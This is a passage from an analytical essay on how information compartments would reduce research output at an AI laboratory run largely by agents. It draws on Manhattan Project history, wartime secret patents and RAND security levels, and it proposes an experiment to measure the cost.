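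Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. As models improve, more research tasks will pass that threshold, and laboratories will have fewer reasons other than secrecy to divide them. The threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained only 37 per cent of the variation in results on data held back for testing. Some teams limited which agents could communicate, but none had to keep information from its own members, so the experiments measure only part of what compartments would do to a team.

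Ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a system to find out how much it matters, should be easy to divide among instances. If ALPINE's staff want to test 40 changes to the training code, they can give each change to a different instance and have the program apply it to a hidden version of the recipe. Each instance needs to see only its own change and the resulting score. Only the table that combines the 40 scores shows which parts of the recipe matter most, so they should restrict access to that table. The results are less reliable when changes interact, as A4 and S3 did.

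Kernel optimisation is another good candidate. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. An agent can make it faster without knowing what the model is for, because it only has to check that the new kernel gives the same answers as the old one, within a small rounding error, in less time. But the agent needs the sizes of the matrices, which reveal something about the architecture. ALPINE's staff could hide the real sizes among false ones, but the agent would then spend some time on sizes that nobody uses.

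Diagnosing an unstable training run is much harder to divide. Suppose the model's error jumps at step 41,200, and each instance checks its own component without finding a fault. The data instance finds that the latest batch contained unusually repetitive text, but similar batches had caused no trouble earlier. The architecture instance finds that some numbers inside the model had grown large, though not large enough to cause a failure in any of its tests. The schedule instance reports that the learning rate had just reached its planned peak.

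All three could have caused the jump together, with the repetitive text pushing the numbers inside the model higher just as the high learning rate made the model most sensitive. This closely resembles a HiddenBench problem. Every instance can see that the error jumped near the peak learning rate, so they may agree to lower the rate. The jump would probably disappear, but training would be slower and ALPINE would lose part of the advantage that made its recipe valuable. Limiting the size of the numbers inside the model might be a better solution, but the architecture instance has no reason to suggest it if it is never told about the repetitive text.

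The program can narrow down the cause without revealing the components. It could restart from weights saved before the jump and rerun the next few hundred steps with ordinary data, with a lower learning rate, and with both. If each change prevents the jump on its own, the data and the learning rate probably both contributed. The program can't swap out the architecture this way, because the saved weights fit only that architecture. The results also wouldn't explain how the data and the learning rate combined to cause the jump.

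Somebody has to look at all three components at once. This could be Dr. Gupta, or a temporary instance that has the logs from the hours around the jump and no outside connections. Whoever finds the cause can then tell the architecture instance to limit the numbers to a certain size, without explaining why.

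## What compartments cost in research output

Compartments can reduce a laboratory's research output in several ways, one of which is by causing mistakes. For example, an architecture instance that limits certain numbers without knowing why may drop the limit from its next design because the limit looks unnecessary.

| Cost | Example at FrontierOrg |
|---|---|
| Missed combinations of ideas | ALPINE has a technique that would make SUMMIT's new dataset twice as useful, but nobody knows about both |
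| Repeated failures | SUMMIT spends a week testing an idea that ALPINE rejected in March |
| Waiting for approval | Dr. Chen's agent stops for two hours until someone releases a summary |
| Extra computation | Each compartment has its own servers, which are idle part of the time |
| Errors made without the wider purpose in view | An agent deletes duplicate passages that ALPINE had repeated deliberately |

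### Missed combinations

Suppose FrontierOrg has twelve research projects, and a result from any one might help any other. There are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of projects. If the company puts the projects into four compartments of three, each compartment contains three pairs, so staff can freely compare only 12 of the 66, or 18 per cent. Of the 220 possible combinations of three projects, only four, or about 2 per cent, lie within one compartment.

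The real loss should be smaller, because many projects have nothing to offer each other. If only 20 of the 66 pairs are useful and the company keeps nine of those together by grouping related projects, it keeps 45 per cent of the useful pairs. A mediated transfer can reconnect others, but only if someone suspects a connection. Dr. Chen knew she needed to ask about the training recipe, but it is more worrying when neither team knows it has half of an answer.

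The physicist Leo Szilard described such a case from the American atomic bomb programme in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944). At Columbia University, he and Enrico Fermi studied nuclear fission while Harold Urey's group worked on separating uranium isotopes. From autumn 1940 the authorities prohibited the free exchange of views between such groups. According to Szilard, this is why he and Fermi failed to see that the separated isotope would make a small bomb possible, even though they had made the relevant measurements. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects, did see it, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

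Szilard was campaigning against compartments when he wrote this, and his account doesn't entirely fit the dates. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls reached the British conclusion in March 1940, before the American restrictions began. Compartments can't explain why the British were first, though they may help explain why the Columbia physicists still hadn't caught up a year later. Szilard also conceded that nobody could say which other inventions the restrictions had prevented, which makes the lost research very hard to measure.

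### Groves's case for compartments

These restrictions began before General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942. The committee that oversaw uranium research had to follow a policy of strict compartments from 1940, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Groves applied the policy on a much larger scale. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and supervisors told workers only what their jobs required, according to the Nuclear Museum.

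Groves defended compartments as efficient as well as secure, arguing in his memoirs that people did more work when they concentrated on their own jobs. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, adds that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical parts of the project. This helps explain his policy, since most of the project's more than 100,000 employees built or ran factories, which they could do without knowing how a bomb worked.

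At Los Alamos, where the bomb's designers needed to combine ideas, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly scientific discussions. In effect, he put the people with the most to learn from each other into one large compartment. This openness also made it easier for Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the laboratory who was spying for the Soviet Union, to learn from his colleagues.

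The Manhattan Project produced working bombs in about three years. Szilard had given the gas diffusion plant for separating uranium and the large water-cooled reactors for making plutonium roughly even odds of success each, and both worked. Groves's compartment rules evidently didn't ruin the project, but there was no comparable project without compartments, so nobody knows how much they slowed the work.

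### Feynman's computing group

The best-known story about Groves's rules slowing research comes from a Los Alamos group that used IBM punch-card machines to calculate how a bomb would explode. The Army had recruited bright young men to run the machines and hadn't told them what the calculations were for. Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that they completed three problems in nine months. After he got permission to explain the work, they improved the methods, worked at night without supervision and completed nine problems in three months.

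*The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) gives similar figures of less than one problem a month at first and 12 in the four months from April to July 1945. But it also describes other changes. In November 1944 the group began using new machines that could multiply three numbers at once, some of which could also divide. In January 1945 Feynman replaced a supervisor who, by Feynman's account, had stopped supervising because he was too busy playing with the machines. Much of the improvement came from using idle machines to run up to three problems at once, with different coloured cards for each.

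Archer thinks Feynman's explanation probably came in April, just before the increase, but his source for it is a volume that contains Feynman's own reminiscences, so he doesn't independently confirm the explanation's effect. This is an anecdote about one group in which several things changed within six months. The explanation may well have mattered, since the operators found some of the improvements themselves, but nobody can say how much of the ninefold increase it caused.

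Part of the effect wouldn't carry over to agents. The operators were excited to learn that they were helping to fight a war, whereas an agent will work through the night on any task. But understanding the calculation should still help an agent. The operators noticed that a mistake on one card at first affected only nearby cards, so they could recalculate about ten cards separately while the full deck of 50 kept running. They had to know how the calculation worked to find this shortcut, but they didn't have to know it was for a bomb. A laboratory could tell an agent what its numbers represent without telling it which product they are for.

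### The safety rules at Oak Ridge

Feynman also described a much more dangerous result of withholding information. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was learning to purify uranium, but most of its staff didn't know what the uranium was for. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited, he saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way. They did, and they didn't know that it could explode.

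The Army had calculated that the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb. It didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so a much smaller amount in solution could start a deadly reaction. Feynman then inspected the plant and found that Segrè had missed some of the danger. One room held boxes of uranium and more boxes were on the other side of the same wall, so a limit on the amount in each room would not have prevented the danger.

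A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that the staff couldn't follow rules unless they understood the reasons for them. The colonel agreed. The staff then formed their own groups to do the calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant.

This is also one man's recollection, but the same thing could plausibly happen between agents. Rules rarely cover every situation, and an agent that doesn't know the reason for a rule can't recognise an exception to it. A mediated transfer should therefore include as much of the reason as its owner can safely release. For example, the architecture instance could receive the message, "Keep these numbers below 50, because larger values made training unstable near the peak learning rate. Ask again if you change the width." This reveals slightly more than the limit alone, but the instance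 is less likely to remove the limit by mistake.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Better evidence comes from the US patent office, which ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret during the war. The inventors couldn't disclose their work or apply for patents abroad, and the office withheld their American patents. It cancelled the orders in bulk when the war ended.

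In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2023) treated the secrecy orders as a natural experiment. The orders affected some firms and technologies much more than others, so he could examine how patenting changed across them. The orders also ended at about the same time, so an application from 1940 could remain secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected technologies until at least 1960, about fifteen years after the secrecy ended. Some firms, especially those outside the wartime research effort, temporarily stopped patenting altogether, according to Gross's summary of the study. Later inventors were also less likely to cite patents that had been secret for a long time. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), based on an early draft of the study, reports that secret patents filed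 in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940. The secrecy also delayed commercial use, but it seems to have kept the technology out of public view.

This is much stronger evidence than a story about one computing group, because it covers thousands of inventions and many firms. The 15 per cent figure still needs some caution, because inventors worked on different things in 1940 and 1945, and citations count only later work that led to a patent. A laboratory also can't assume its own compartments would have an effect of this size, because Dr. Chen can request a summary from ALPINE, while an outside inventor in 1943 usually didn't know that a secret patent existed.

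The lasting move away from restricted technologies is probably more of a risk with people than with agents. A firm that couldn't sell or license an invention had good reason to work on something else. A researcher may likewise avoid ALPINE if she can't publish her work or discuss it with friends, but an agent works on whatever the laboratory assigns.

### Waiting for approval

Suppose an agent needs eight hours for a task and must stop three times for approvals that take two hours each. The task takes 8 + (3 × 2) = 14 hours, and the agent spends 43 per cent of that time waiting. If a better model works faster but the people who approve its requests don't, waiting takes up a larger share of the total.

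| Speed of the agent | Hours working | Hours waiting | Total hours | Share spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 6 | 14 | 43% |
| Twice as fast | 4 | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Four times as fast | 2 | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| Eight times as fast | 1 | 6 | 7 | 86% |

An agent that works eight times as fast finishes the task only twice as fast. Even an infinitely fast agent would take six hours. These figures assume a reviewer is always available. If the agent makes a request at 6 p.m. and the ALPINE reviewer returns at 9 a.m., that approval alone takes at least 15 hours.

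The laboratory can run other agents on the same chips in the meantime, much as the Los Alamos group ran several problems at once. This keeps total output up but doesn't finish any particular task sooner. Feynman met this limit when a colleague needed one result within about a month. His group was finishing nearly two problems a month, but each took much longer than two weeks because the group ran several in parallel.

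Delays matter most when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A chain of 20 of these tasks would take 160 hours without approvals and 280 with them. The fastest agent in the table would take 20 hours without approvals and 140 with them. If an agent can predict what it will need, it can make all three requests at the start of a task and wait two hours instead of six. Research agents often can't predict this, because they may discover that they need a document only halfway through the work.

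### Repeated failures and idle chips

Teams that can't see each other's results will repeat some failures. Suppose published papers contain 100 promising ideas, and each of four compartments tests 30 of them at random. Together they run 120 tests, but on average they cover only 100 × (1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>) ≈ 76 different ideas. The other 44 tests are repeats. Copies of one model may tend to pick the same ideas. If all four compartments chose the same 30, there would be 90 repeats.

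Repeating some tests is useful. If a test wrongly rejects a good idea one time in five, two independent tests will both reject it only one time in 25. But a laboratory should choose which tests to repeat instead of leaving it to chance. It could keep a register of failed ideas that every team can search. The register would need limits too, because a list of everything ALPINE has tried and rejected would reveal much about what it is working on.

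Giving each compartment its own computers also requires more hardware. Suppose each of four compartments needs 250 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 75. To cover demand two standard deviations above the average, each needs 400 chips, or 1,600 in total. If the four shared their chips and their demand varied independently, the standard deviation of the total would be 150, so 1,300 chips would give the same margin. Separation therefore requires 23 per cent more chips in this example, on top of any computation that the software uses to check labels or run a second model.

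### RAND's experts on productivity

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security levels 1 and 2 to cause little disruption. At level 3 the constraints become noticeable, and at levels 4 and 5 they are likely to change how the whole organisation works. The experts they consulted mostly agreed about this. Whether they emphasised the need for strong security or its expense, they generally accepted that it was both necessary and expensive. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost to a particular organisation. The RAND framework deliberately leaves that decision to each laboratory and doesn't estimate how much research would be lost.

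Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out the level 5 rule against belonging to two of the most sensitive compartments as "particularly challenging with AI research" because researchers often need to combine techniques from several areas. In the example with twelve projects, the rule would leave no one able to compare the other 54 pairs. An organisation would have to divide its work so that few people needed to make such comparisons, which is difficult when it doesn't yet know which ideas belong together.

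Many of the other burdens at the highest levels fall on people. Travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and possibly a requirement to live on site would not slow down an agent. A laboratory that relies mainly on agents might therefore find these levels less disruptive than RAND's experts expected. But level 4 bans AI coding assistants that run outside the laboratory's own systems. This would hinder a company with its own leading model only a little, but it would hinder one that depends on another company's model much more.

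### How to measure the cost

Measuring the effect of compartments on research output directly would mean giving research or coding agents the same tasks with different access to repositories, past results and tools. None of the experiments discussed so far did this for a compartmented laboratory. HiddenBench and *Silo-Bench* divided information among agents that were free to share it, and the tests of FIDES and CaMeL used mostly office tasks. It is unclear whether any laboratory has measured the effect on its own research.

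FrontierOrg could measure how much compartments reduce research output by using problems it has already solved. It would choose about 400 of them, restore its documents to their state before it solved each one, and give every problem to several instances of one model with equal computing budgets. The model must not have learned the solutions in training. Each group of instances would work under different rules.

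| Group | What its agents receive | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | Documents from all twelve projects | The baseline |
| B | Their own compartment's documents, with immediate answers to approved requests | Lost information, compared with A |
| C | The same as B, but each answer takes two hours | Waiting, compared with B |
| D | The same as B, plus a register of failed ideas | Repeated failures, compared with B |
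| E | The same as B, plus an explanation of the project's purpose | Errors made without the wider purpose in view, compared with B |

Group C is needed because a two-hour delay might make results worse as well as later, since agents with a deadline might stop asking questions and guess. Group B could also do better than group A on some problems. This would support Groves's claim about concentration, because agents, like people, can waste time on irrelevant documents.

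If agents in group A solve 50 per cent of the problems and those in group B solve 40 per cent, a standard statistical test with about 390 problems per group would detect the difference four times out of five. At eight hours per problem, the two groups would need about 6,200 hours of work, which 100 instances could finish in under three days. The same work would take human researchers more than three person-years. Two fresh instances of the same model can also attempt the same problem, one with ALPINE's documents and one without, whereas a person who has read the documents can't work as though she hadn't.

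The experiment would probably underestimate the harm from missed combinations. It uses only problems that the company solved, so it leaves out discoveries that nobody made because the pieces were in different compartments. An average also gives little weight to rare discoveries, though a single discovery like the small bomb could be worth more than hundreds of ordinary results. FrontierOrg should therefore look at what the agents in group A discovered as well as how many problems they solved.

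### Costs that agents can reduce

Agents can take over much of the writing that compartments require. Suppose an approval takes two hours because an ALPINE researcher spends 90 minutes writing a summary and a reviewer spends 30 minutes checking it. An agent inside ALPINE could draft the summary in a couple of minutes. The three approvals in the 14-hour task would then take about an hour and a half instead of six hours, and the whole task would take about nine and a half hours.

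A person who understands the recipe should still review each draft, because agents are poor judges of what to leave out. Review soon becomes the bottleneck. If 1,000 agents a day each needed three summaries, and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 1,500 hours, a full day's work for nearly 190 people. ALPINE's owner could reduce the load by reusing approved summaries for anyone entitled to the same information.

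Deliberately duplicating work may sometimes be cheaper than asking. If SUMMIT's agent needs to know whether shuffling the training data matters, it could test this on a small model overnight instead of waiting for ALPINE's answer. The agent's time costs very little, but the chips may be expensive, and the result may not hold for a large model. If the test succeeds, SUMMIT may also have its own copy of one of ALPINE's secrets. Duplication is therefore better suited to routine facts than to the main parts of a recipe.

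Fresh instances could help most with missed combinations. Each month, FrontierOrg could start a temporary instance for each of the 54 pairs of projects that the compartments separate. The instance would read a short description of both projects, report only whether the two teams should exchange information, and then shut down. If the answer was yes, the owners of the two compartments would decide what to release.

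This wouldn't catch everything, because a short description may omit the detail that matters. The instances would also need strict limits on where they could send their answers, since one trick that worked on all of them could expose the descriptions of every project. Each "yes" is also a small disclosure, because it tells ALPINE's owner that another team has something relevant to the recipe.
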